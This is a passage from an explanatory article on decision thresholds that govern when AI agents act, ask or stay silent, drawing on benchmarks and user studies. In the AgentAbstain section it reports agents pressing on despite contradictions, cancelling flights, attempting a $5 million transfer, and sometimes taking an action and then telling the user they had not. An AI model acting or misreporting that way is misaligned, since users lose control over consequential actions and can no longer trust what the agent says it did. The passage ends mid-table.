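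Few of the tools that agents use to change things seem to meet all three. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, of which 203 do more than read data. They labelled 31 of the 203 as exactly reversible and gave 115 the most severe label, which covers sending content to outsiders. The true number of exactly reversible tools may be lower than 31, because Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, including all 31, and judged only two to be exactly reversible. Sufi made most of these ratings by approving an AI's proposals. Agents use some tools far more than others, so these counts don't show what share of an agent's actions a user could reverse.

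Undoing an agent's action can also cause new damage. When Waghmare and Sufi simulated a colleague editing a file after the agent had changed it, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work. Merging the versions kept both sets of edits if they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added to it later. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check comparing the two states would have missed the loss.

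Developers are building better ways to undo what agents do. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's working memory and its environment to the same checkpoint, while letting the agent keep what it learned from the failed attempt. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback their rarest capability, and undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

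Even a perfect undo function is useless if the user doesn't notice the error. Suppose wrongly deleting a folder loses 20, or 0.3 if the user restores it in time, and users catch 95% of such errors. Then

*L* = 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.29,

and more than three quarters of it comes from the one error in twenty that nobody catches. The ask–act threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.86. A designer who assumed that users catch every error would set it at 0.50, and the agent would delete folders on little more than a coin toss.

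Users who want to catch every error have to check even the work the assistant did correctly. In the appointment example with *L* at 0.3, if each check lowers the user's utility by 0.1, *B* falls to 0.9 and *L* rises to 0.4. If users don't recheck an appointment they have just confirmed, *c*₁ falls to 0.1, because asking now saves them the check. The ask–act threshold is then 0.75, so checking cancels most of the drop from 0.82 to 0.50.

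The developers in the field study that followed the pilot had reason to check the assistant's suggestions, since only 27% rated them as reliable. One said a suggestion had "messed up the code file", so the developer undid the changes and pasted the useful parts in by hand.

### An experiment with programming assistants

How often an assistant offers help can matter more to users than what the help achieves. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with GPT-4o, a model now long out of date. In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 65 students wrote code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, in random order. The tasks included extending an online store and working with an unfamiliar software package.

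Two restrained versions offered up to three suggestions when the student had been idle for five seconds, waited at least 20 seconds between offers, and offered nothing while the student was typing. Each suggestion began as a one-sentence summary that the student could open. If the code produced an error, the assistant offered help at once. One of these versions could also preview a suggestion as marked changes in the student's own code. The third, persistent version waited five seconds between offers instead of 20, offered five suggestions instead of three, and lacked some of the instructions given to the others.

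| Version | Gain in tests passed, compared with the ordinary assistant | Share of its users who preferred it to the ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained, with previews | 12.1% | 80% |
| Restrained, without previews | 18.0% | 90% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

All three gains were statistically significant. The persistent version raised productivity about as much as the restrained one with previews, yet fewer than half of its users preferred it to an assistant that never interrupted. Users called it "distracting" and "annoying". A designer who looked only at finished work would have missed this dislike. But Chen and colleagues changed three things at once in the persistent version, so how often it interrupted may not be the only reason users disliked it.

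The gains are harder to attribute to proactive help, because the ordinary assistant couldn't see the student's code and the proactive ones could. Some students gave that as their reason for preferring the proactive version. An ordinary assistant with access to the code might have closed much of the gap. This doesn't affect the comparison among the proactive versions, which all had access. The difference between 12.1% and 18.0% is within the margin of error, so previews brought no clear gain in productivity.

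Even continuous help can be useful if it matches the user's progress. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested smart glasses that guide people step by step through tasks such as making tea. To avoid intruding at the wrong moment, the system checks its latest estimate of the user's progress against earlier ones. Of 20 participants, 90% found the help useful, and people who didn't know the task agreed particularly strongly.

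### What a needless question costs

How much a question bothers the user depends largely on what it offers. In the *ProAgent* study, 20 people rated help that several systems, including *ProAgent*, had generated from recordings of the participants' own days. Three quarters said *ProAgent* was not intrusive, and the rest were neutral. Some participants complained that the competing systems often asked whether they needed help, which they often saw as an unnecessary interruption. They preferred useful information, such as a train's arrival time or a discount.

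These were comments, not the result of a controlled comparison, and the competing systems also interrupted more often and at less relevant moments, which may have made their questions seem worse. But the preference makes sense, because "Do you need help?" makes the user stop and work out what the help might be, whereas an arrival time needs no reply. If showing the time unasked bothers the user no more than a question would, *L* is no larger than *c*₀, so asking can't be the best option and the assistant should either show the time or say nothing.

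When an assistant is about to email a client, it can't offer information instead of asking a question, but it can make the question specific. "Send Anna the summary for Thursday's board meeting?" lets the user judge the action itself and quickly say no.

Careful wording may not remove every downside of unrequested help, because some people dislike it however it arrives. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 571 full-time workers to imagine preparing a client presentation with an AI add-on. In one version, the workers asked for help; in another, the AI offered help and waited for them to accept; and in the third, it presented a finished draft unasked. Participants then rated how much the help made them doubt their own competence.

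The average rating was 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the unrequested draft. Waiting for consent made no reliable difference. The participants only imagined the situation, and people expect to be judged on a presentation, so the effect may be weaker for calendar entries.

If users do feel this way, the discomfort comes with every unrequested offer or action, whether or not they want the help. If it is set at 0.1 in the running example, *B* falls to 0.9, *L* rises to 1.1 and *c*₀ doubles to 0.2. The silence–ask threshold rises from 0.11 to 0.22, but the ask–act threshold stays at 0.82 because asking and acting have become worse by the same amount. This discomfort is therefore a reason to speak up less often, but not a reason to ask before acting.

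### Waiting until the user is ready

An offer to schedule an appointment can annoy a user who would welcome it a few seconds later, because they may still be reading the email that proposes the appointment. To find out how long LookOut should wait, Horvitz's team recorded how long users took to call up the scheduling service themselves after opening a message.

The delay grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, slowly for short messages, faster for medium ones, then levelling off. In the one-user sample that Horvitz plots, the delays were all within about ten seconds. LookOut used a curve like this by default and could fit a new one to each user, or users could set a fixed delay. The measurements show when people were ready to start scheduling, which is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for when they would welcome an offer.

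Message length is a poor guide to whether someone is ready for help in more open-ended work. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, 16 people explored a dashboard of public data while an assistant followed their screen, speech and clicks. Thirteen agreed that it generally stepped in at appropriate moments. But one participant felt pressured and self-conscious when it responded to a half-formed thought, and another found it "a step ahead of me".

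Natural breaks in the work seem to be better moments for an assistant to make an offer. In the five-day field study of developers, the assistant made 229 offers at three kinds of moment. Developers took up 52% of offers made just after they committed a change (saved finished work to the project's history), 46% of those made after a vague request to the AI, and 31% of those made after they rejected an AI edit. The offers differed in content as well as timing, so timing may explain only part of the gap.

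### What silence keeps open

An assistant that stays silent can usually still act later, when it may know more. Suppose the goal probability for an appointment is 0.5, so asking now is worth 0.35. The assistant expects another message in the thread within ten minutes, which is equally likely to raise the probability to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. In the first case it will act, and in the second it will stay silent. If waiting loses a fraction *d* of the benefit, the value of waiting is

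0.5 × [0.9(1 − *d*) − 0.1] = 0.40 − 0.45*d*.

Waiting is better than asking now as long as *d* is below 0.11. If the assistant can't ask, acting now and never acting are both worth zero, and waiting is better until *d* reaches 0.89. An assistant that always assigns silence a value of zero ignores the value of waiting and steps in too early.

How quickly help loses its value depends on the task. *ProAgent*'s participants marked the period in which they would have accepted each piece of help. These periods averaged 2.8 minutes, which is long enough to wait for a pause in a conversation but not for the end of a meeting. An alert that a train is about to leave is worthless after it has gone, as is an offer to make an appointment the user has already made.

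Waiting can also confuse users who can't tell that the assistant has chosen to wait. When the assistant stayed silent, some participants in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* thought it was slow or was waiting for a direct question. Participants then saw a log of moments when it had chosen not to step in, with its reasons. All 16 agreed that the log helped them understand how it decided, though one still disagreed with a decision and responded to the entry with "Don't stay silent next time."

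### Asking early or late in a long task

An agent that has started a task also loses by waiting to ask, because each step may build on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They tested four models on 84 task versions, each missing a piece of information, in more than 6,000 runs overall. The agents couldn't ask questions. A message supplied the missing information at a set point, after 10% to 90% of the steps the agent normally needed with full instructions.

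The table shows the share of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks using software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know what to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
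|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% most of the advantage was gone. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it by exploring. On SWE-Bench Pro, even very late information helped.

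Gulati and colleagues overgeneralise when they conclude that clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. This holds for information about inputs on MCP-Atlas, where success fell to 0.25 when the information came 90% of the way through the task. But on SWE-Bench Pro, agents always did better with late information about goals, inputs or constraints than with none. In a third set of simulated office tasks, agents succeeded so rarely that timing made little visible difference. Each row of the table covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences, such as the rise from 0.67 to 0.81, probably mean nothing.

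Late answers also waste work. In the office tasks, when an agent got the information 90% of the way through, 21.7% of its earlier steps were ones a fully informed agent would not have taken. When the information came 10% of the way through, none were.

When Gulati and colleagues let agents decide when to ask questions in 300 office-task sessions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of them, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but a designer can avoid relying on the model's timing by making it settle the goal with the user before its first step. Answering then is probably also easier for the user, who has just written the request and is still thinking about it. A question about which file to use can wait until the agent has looked for the answer itself.

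### Repeated false alarms

The tenth needless question of the day may be worse than the first, in which case *c*₀ is not fixed. Suppose each needless question in the past hour adds 0.1 to the cost of the next. After three, *c*₀ is 0.4 and the silence–ask threshold has risen from 0.11 to 0.33. A needless question now also makes later ones worse, so an assistant that expects to ask several more should add that effect to the cost of the current one.

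Frequent offers annoy people. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) tested an AI helper that commented after each change players made in a game, and four of ten players named its interruptions as a drawback. They rarely objected to the advice itself. In the programming experiment, students opened 9.5 suggestions per task from the persistent assistant and copied 2.1 (under a quarter). With the restrained version without previews, they opened 6.4 and copied 3.1 (about half). This is consistent with frequent offers wasting students' attention, but the differences were not statistically significant.

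Just after a rejection seems to be a particularly bad time to make another offer. In the field study, developers dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a rejected edit, compared with 23% of those that followed a vague request. One developer said the offers after a rejection felt "like advertisement", though the designers had taken the rejection as a sign that the developer still needed help.

There is less evidence that annoyance builds up over days. The developers took up offers at about the same rate throughout the five days, which suggests that repetition alone doesn't make people less likely to take up a well-timed offer. But the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to 8 over that period. If the most annoyed developers stopped first, the rate among those who remained could stay level while annoyance grew.

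An assistant can easily avoid many repeated reminders. *ProAgent* withholds a message that closely resembles a recent one and ignores objects that the user only glances at. Without these two checks, it displayed nearly twice as many reminders, while its F1 score hardly changed. *ProAgent* also learns from complaints. If a user says they don't want bus times at a certain stop, it stores that preference with the location and stays silent there next time. In tests, preferences learned this way reduced false alarms by 5.8% and raised F1 by 5.1%.

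## Putting the rule into a language-model agent

After choosing thresholds, a designer still has to make the agent follow them. LookOut was an ordinary program, so Horvitz's team could write the comparison into its code. A language-model agent decides what to do next by generating text, and its training has already given it habits about when to act and when to ask. The designer can state the costs in the agent's instructions, train the agent to respond to them, or leave the decision to separate code.

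### What agents do when nobody sets a threshold

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested these habits on 263 pairs of tasks that agents carried out with simulated tools. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task is the same except for one change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or a record that contradicts the request, which means the agent should refuse or ask instead. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

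The 17 models got 45.7% of the pairs right on average. They were correct on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. The table shows the two best models and the one with the largest gap.

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should hold back | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
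| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

The top two are tied only if both errors are equally bad. Suppose the two kinds of task are equally common, each failure to act loses *B*, and each failure to hold back loses *L*. Over 100 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro loses 9.5*B* + 34.6*L* and Opus loses 23.5*B* + 21.0*L*. Opus is therefore the better choice as soon as *L* is slightly larger than *B*. If *L* is ten times *B*, Gemini loses about half as much again. (This overstates the harm for both, because many failures to hold back were silent halts, in which the agent did nothing but didn't tell the user why.)

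In the tasks where they should have held back, these agents refused or asked 63.0% of the time when the task involved a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 62.0% when it only involved a report. An agent with anything like an ask–act threshold would have held back noticeably more often on changes, where a mistake could do damage.

Agents sometimes failed even when they had the information they needed. On tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output and carried on. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents took the action and then told the user they had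 not.

Newer models have replaced most of these, but better models don't necessarily hold back more reliably. Across successive versions, Claude and Gemini improved at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek got better at acting and worse at holding back. *UtilityBench* (2026), which assigns each question its own cost of error, similarly found that GPT-5.6 Sol answers more accurately than GPT-5 but has lower utility because it refuses fewer of the questions it should refuse.

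Other tests measure only one of the two errors. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 models on six behaviors that help users stay in control, including asking clarifying questions, and found low to moderate support overall. In the clarification test, a language model marks each reply out of ten and takes off four points if the questions miss the most important gap in the request. Every request in this test lacks something crucial, so an assistant that asks about everything loses no points. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on a few assumptions.

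### The thresholds agents already have

An agent's default behavior implies a cost ratio, just as a user's chosen threshold does. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) estimated this ratio for eight models. Each model predicted a human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either acted on its prediction or handed the case to a person. The researchers told the model how often a simple rule had been right in similar cases, and estimated the accuracy at which the model would hand over half its cases.

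If passing on a case always costs *T* and a right action costs nothing, the best threshold is 1 − *T*/*L*, as with Kohn's error-free medical test. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio implied by each model's threshold.

| Model | Estimated threshold | Implied cost of a wrong action, if passing on a case costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
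| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none fits |

Neither a model's size nor its developer predicts its threshold. A company that moved an agent from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would unintentionally treat errors as only a fifth as bad as before. A designer therefore has to measure the default threshold again after every change of model, even if the instructions stay the same.

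### Stating the costs in the instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent what its errors cost. This needs no training, and the designer can state different costs for different actions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as passing on the case, so the models should have acted only when their chance of being right was above 75%. The table shows how often each model made the right choice under that rule.

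| Model | No costs stated | Costs stated | More reasoning, no costs stated | Costs stated and more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Both models did best when they were told the costs and allowed to reason about them. Reasoning alone made Qwen pass on fewer cases, much as extra reasoning made models ask fewer questions in REVOIR's tests. The best result was 87.1%, so about one choice in eight was still wrong, even though the researchers had supplied both the cost ratio and an accuracy figure.

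Models respond less to penalties when they have to judge their own accuracy. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) gave models difficult exam questions and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. At 100 times the reward, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

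The wording of the offer to abstain can affect how often a model abstains more than the stated threshold does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstentions by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised them. A designer who saw only the jump to 91% might wrongly conclude that the models were following the threshold.

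*I-CALM* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-5 mini. The scoring scheme gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so the model should have answered only when its probability of being right was above 0.7. Raising the penalty to 100 moves that threshold to 0.994, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 lowered that share to 28.5%. This response still wasn't rational, because no answer could then earn as much as abstaining and the model should have stopped answering.

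Telling a model that it will be penalized for asking questions can make it ask more often. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored answers out of 100 and told models how many points they would lose for each clarifying question. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked in 24% of conversations when there was no penalty and in 50% when the penalty was 20 points. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often with the penalty, in 22% of conversations compared with 34% without it.

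These failures could come from estimating the probability poorly or from not weighing that probability against the costs. Moon separated the two by telling each model the probability that its answer was right. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04, so better calibration wouldn't have helped them much.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. In one task, the models estimated the probability that a student would drop out and decided whether to offer support. The penalty was 100 for unneeded support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so the threshold for offering support was 100/1,100, or about 0.09. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half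 of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Reasoning step by step cut this to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models.

Yamin and colleagues also found that mentioning the payoffs changed the models' probability estimates. The estimates moved by roughly 0.2 more than random variation would explain, even though the evidence about the student was the same. Stating the costs can therefore distort the probability the designer compares with the threshold. To avoid this, the designer can first ask for the probability in a separate prompt that doesn't mention the costs.

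### Training the behavior in

Training changes the agent's behavior directly, but every training reward implies a cost ratio, whether or not the designer chose it. A common scheme gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this sets the threshold at 0.5, so the scheme trains the model to treat *L* as equal to *B*. Raising the threshold to 0.98 requires changing the score for a wrong answer to −49.

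*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a training method that rewards asking only when the request is ambiguous.

| Request | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Let *q* be the probability that the request is ambiguous. Asking earns 0.3*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*) on average, and not asking earns −0.3*q*. Asking is better if

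0.6*q* − 0.3 > −0.3*q*

*q* > 1/3.

Failing to ask when the request is ambiguous lowers the reward by 0.6, twice the 0.3 lost by asking when it is clear. The agent should therefore ask when the probability that the request is ambiguous is above 1/3. Multiplying both losses by the same positive number leaves this threshold unchanged.

CIGAsk also rewards the quality of the final answer. If asking raises the answer's score by another 0.3 when the request is ambiguous, the threshold drops to 0.25. To train the agent to ask useful questions, CIGAsk adds a further reward based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, as measured by a copy of the model that doesn't change during training.

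Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o playing the user. The trained model asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Without the rewards in the table, it did so on about 17% and 4%. But only about 16% of the requests were ambiguous, so by these rates roughly three in five of the trained model's questions were needless. Gemma 2 9B, trained with the same rewards, asked on about 81% of the ambiguous requests and only 3% of the clear ones, so about one in six of its questions was needless. The reward sets the ratio that training aims for, but the designer still has to measure what each model learns.

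A fixed ratio is also wrong for an agent that both highlights dates and deletes folders. Berant and colleagues instead gave the model the costs as part of its input. They had one model play a user with an ambiguous question and another play the assistant, under different costs for each clarifying question and each word in the answer. The assistant could answer, cover several interpretations or ask. For each set of costs, they found which sequence of actions scored best on average over everything the user might have meant, which kept them from rewarding lucky guesses. They then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence.

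The trained model, Gemma 2 9B, asked a question in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, 43% when the penalty was 2 points per question and 18% when it was 20. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it had not seen in training. But it often changed its behavior on the wrong requests, which a designer would miss by checking only how often it asked overall. When the higher penalty should have changed whether it asked, it made the right change in 45% of cases on general-knowledge requests and 62% on requests about financial documents.

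Training a model to write out the calculation gives more consistent results, provided it has the right numbers. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy figure, compute the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of passing on the case. It then made the right choice almost every time, at cost ratios from 2 to 50 and on a kind of decision it had not trained on. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but at a cost ratio of 4, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right.

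Trained models can also fail when the wording changes. In the study by Yamin and colleagues, training carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing the same costs. With a completely new type of description, models that answered without reasoning still made between 16% and 43% of their decisions inconsistently. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow stated thresholds, but it didn't follow new ones consistently, and adding one line to its prompt stopped it from abstaining.

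### Deciding outside the model

In a separate step, the model supplies a probability and ordinary code compares it with the threshold, as in *PRISM*'s gate. The designer can change *L* without retraining anything. Moon points out that, with this design, raising the threshold can never make the system answer more often.

The code can also recalculate the threshold as a task goes on. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior agent that can hand its task to a more reliable senior one. The junior should hand over if its probability of success is below

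*s* − *h*/*L* + *nk*/*L*,

where *s* is the senior's probability of success, *h* the cost of handing over, *n* the number of steps left and *k* the cost of each step. If *s* is 0.95, *h* is 0.5, *L* is 10 and *k* is 0.02, the threshold is 0.94 with 20 steps left and 0.90 at the end. Handing over early saves the cost of the remaining steps. The threshold can't approach 1 as *L* grows, because the senior also makes mistakes.

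Wang and colleagues tested how much a separate step helps by using code to apply the correct threshold to their models' stated confidence. On the hardest exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average utility of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten still scored below zero, which is what a model would have scored by never answering. The code applied the threshold correctly, but the stated confidence was far too high. Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 0.89, with a calibration error of 0.50.

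Recalibration helps if the cases used for it resemble the agent's work. In Moon's tests, applying a threshold of 0.5 to recalibrated probabilities clearly did better than the "I abstain" line. But when Moon calibrated the models on one set of trivia questions and tested them on another, this method did worse than that line at a threshold of 0.75.

Code also needs a cost for every action, and models often fail to detect when one is missing. Yamin and colleagues removed one or both error costs from half of their cases and replaced them with irrelevant details. Without training or step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. The researchers then trained one model to check for missing costs and another to decide the complete cases. For five of the six base models, this pair performed best, handling 88% to 99% of cases correctly.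 When a single model did both jobs, its decisions got worse.

The code must compare the probability with the threshold before it lets the agent use a tool, for example to send an email or cancel a flight. Instructing the agent to check first can't guarantee this, since some agents have acted first and noticed the problem afterwards. Even with the check in code, a wrong action can still get through if the agent overlooks a contradiction and reports a high probability.

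### Gumbo's ratings

Most of these experiments supplied the costs. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model estimate them for Gumbo, an assistant that learns about its user from screenshots. When one of the researchers received a wedding invitation, Gumbo found a place to rent a suit within his budget.

1. It writes statements about the user, such as "needs to budget", each with a confidence score.
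2. When it adds a statement, it retrieves related ones and has Llama 3.3 70B propose five suggestions.
3. The model estimates the probability *P* that the user would find a suggestion valuable.
4. The model rates from 1 to 10 the suggestion's benefit, the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a miss and how quickly the benefit will decay.
5. Code compares the expected utility of showing the suggestion with that of staying silent.

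With *b* for the benefit, *f* for the cost of a false alarm and *m* for the cost of a miss, Gumbo shows the suggestion if

*Pb* − (1 − *P*)*f* > −*Pm*

*P* > *f* / (*b* + *m* + *f*).

This is the action threshold *L*/(*B* + *L*), where *L* is *f* and *B* is *b* + *m*. Decay isn't part of this comparison. If the model's ratings are 6 for the benefit, 4 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm, the threshold is 5/15 = 0.33.

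The ratings let Gumbo start without users having to state any costs. But the formula needs ratios, and these ratings, like those in the survey by Mittal and colleagues, give only a rank order. A benefit rated 5 may also be smaller than a cost rated 5.

The scale also limits how cautious Gumbo can be. The highest possible threshold is 10/12 = 0.83, when a false alarm is rated 10 and the benefit and the miss are each rated 1. That is high enough for a suggestion the user can ignore, but an action whose possible loss is 100 times its possible gain needs a threshold of 0.99.

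Adding *b* and *m* can also count the same benefit twice, the mistake Elkan warned about. Finding the suit rental counts as a benefit and not finding it counts as a miss, but the user gains only one suit. If all three ratings are 6, the threshold is 0.33 when the benefit is counted twice and 0.50 when it is counted once. A designer could avoid this by asking the model for a single comparison between showing the suggestion and staying silent. Asking how many useful suggestions would make up for an unwanted one would also remove the upper limit. The designer would still have to check the model's answers against users' own.

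Shaikh and colleagues found that too many suggestions occasionally got through. They attributed this to the formula, which treats each suggestion as independent of others shown around the same time, and limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute. Low thresholds may also have contributed, because Gumbo shows anything with a probability above a third when the three ratings are equal.

The evidence for Gumbo's probabilities is indirect. Eighteen people judged statements that the underlying system had written about them from their email. About 76% were correct, and the confidence scores tended to be too low. But a system can correctly infer that someone is going to a wedding and still wrongly predict whether they want help finding a suit. Five people then used Gumbo itself for five days, and two asked to keep it. All five went through the same procedure, so the study can't show how much the threshold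 contributed.

### Thresholds and fixed rules

Gumbo uses a threshold only to decide whether to show a suggestion. Fixed rules and the user's settings control the rest.

| Decision | What settles it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to show a suggestion | Expected utility | Threshold |
| How often to show one | At most once a minute | Fixed rule |
| Whether to carry out a suggestion unasked | Only if it has no irreversible side effects | Fixed rule |
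| Whether to use external tools | Off until the user turns them on | User's permission |

Gumbo is therefore allowed to search for a suit on its own but not to order one. This limit applies no matter how sure the agent is, as do the standing rules in Yan's simulated day.

A fixed limit of one suggestion a minute is harder to justify, because a trivial suggestion can use up the minute just before an urgent one arrives. Raising the false-alarm cost with each recent suggestion, as with repeated questions, would also prevent too many suggestions but would still allow the urgent one.

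For actions that can do serious harm, the designer should put both the permission check and the threshold in code that runs before the tool is called. Stating the costs of error in the instructions is enough for minor choices, such as whether to ask about the tone of a draft, because an agent that ignores those costs does little damage.

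## Testing and adjusting the thresholds in use

An agent can apply a threshold exactly and still choose badly if the costs or probabilities behind it are wrong. To find and fix these errors, the designer has to compare what the agent did with what its users wanted, then correct whichever cost or probability was wrong.

### Counting the silent moments

An evaluation should score every moment when the agent could have stepped in, including those when it rightly stayed silent. Scoring only the agent's offers leaves out the times it should have stepped in but didn't, and gives it no credit for leaving the user alone. Tang and colleagues recommend fixing these moments in advance, for example by time slice or by event. For each one, the log should record what the agent could observe, which options it had, what it chose, how confident it was and how the user responded.

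They also want evaluators to start by reporting how often users needed help. If users need help at only 2% of moments, an agent that never speaks is right 98% of the time. Tang and colleagues count an intervention as correct only if it falls within the period when help was acceptable, and they count only one success per need. Three reminders about the same train within that period are therefore one success and two false alarms.

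When an assistant stays silent, usually nobody knows what the user wanted. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing a speech agent on planted events with known answers. The agent sits in on a meeting and speaks up when the group lacks or misstates a fact from a shared document. The test used generated discussions of 180 research papers, with 24 events planted in each, some of which called for silence. The agent stayed silent in 97% of the 1,440 cases where participants corrected an error or answered a question themselves. It spoke up for 91% of 1,800 gaps in the group's knowledge and 77% of 720 misstatements.

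By these figures, Jarvis spoke needlessly about 43 times. But the discussions contained roughly 46,000 other turns, and a false-alarm rate of 1% on those would add about 460 needless interventions. Tang and colleagues recommend counting false interventions per hour, which would include these.

Planted events are useful for testing when a document shows who is right. The designer of a calendar assistant has to ask users whether they wanted an appointment, because no document shows that.

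### Why F1 and acceptance rate mislead

Suppose users want help at 50 of 100 moments, *B* is 1 and *L* is 5. The table compares three policies, assuming that users accept exactly the actions they want.

| Policy | Right actions | Wrong actions | F1 | Acceptance rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 48 | 20 | 0.81 | 71% | −52 |
| Y | 20 | 1 | 0.56 | 95% | +15 |
| Z | 5 | 0 | 0.18 | 100% | +5 |

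Policy X has the best F1, yet its users would be better off with no assistant at all. F1 can be written as

2 × right actions / (2 × right actions + false alarms + misses),

so a false alarm lowers it exactly as much as a miss does. Here a false alarm does five times as much harm. *PRISM*'s comparison of cut-offs was hard to interpret for the same reason.

Policy Z has the highest acceptance rate, but it helps only five times and is worth a third as much as Y. An agent trained to maximise acceptance rate will learn to speak only when it is nearly certain. Tang and colleagues add that a high rate can come from easy users or persuasive defaults.

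Accurate predictions don't guarantee a good result either. Tang and colleagues cite work on an "intervention paradox", in which a system predicts failures well but lowers the overall success rate by stepping in. This can happen because interventions that rescue some failing attempts can also spoil others that would have succeeded.

### Comparing policies when the cost ratio is disputed

Ranking policies by utility requires a value for *L*/*B*, and people may disagree about it. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) avoids choosing one value by comparing policies over a range of them. The *net benefit* of a policy is the number of right actions minus *L*/*B* times the number of wrong actions, all divided by the number of moments. A net benefit of 0.15 is as good as 15 right actions and no wrong ones in every 100 moments. A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold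 *p**, with one line for each policy.

| Policy | *L*/*B* = 1 (*p** = 0.50) | 2 (0.67) | 5 (0.83) | 20 (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
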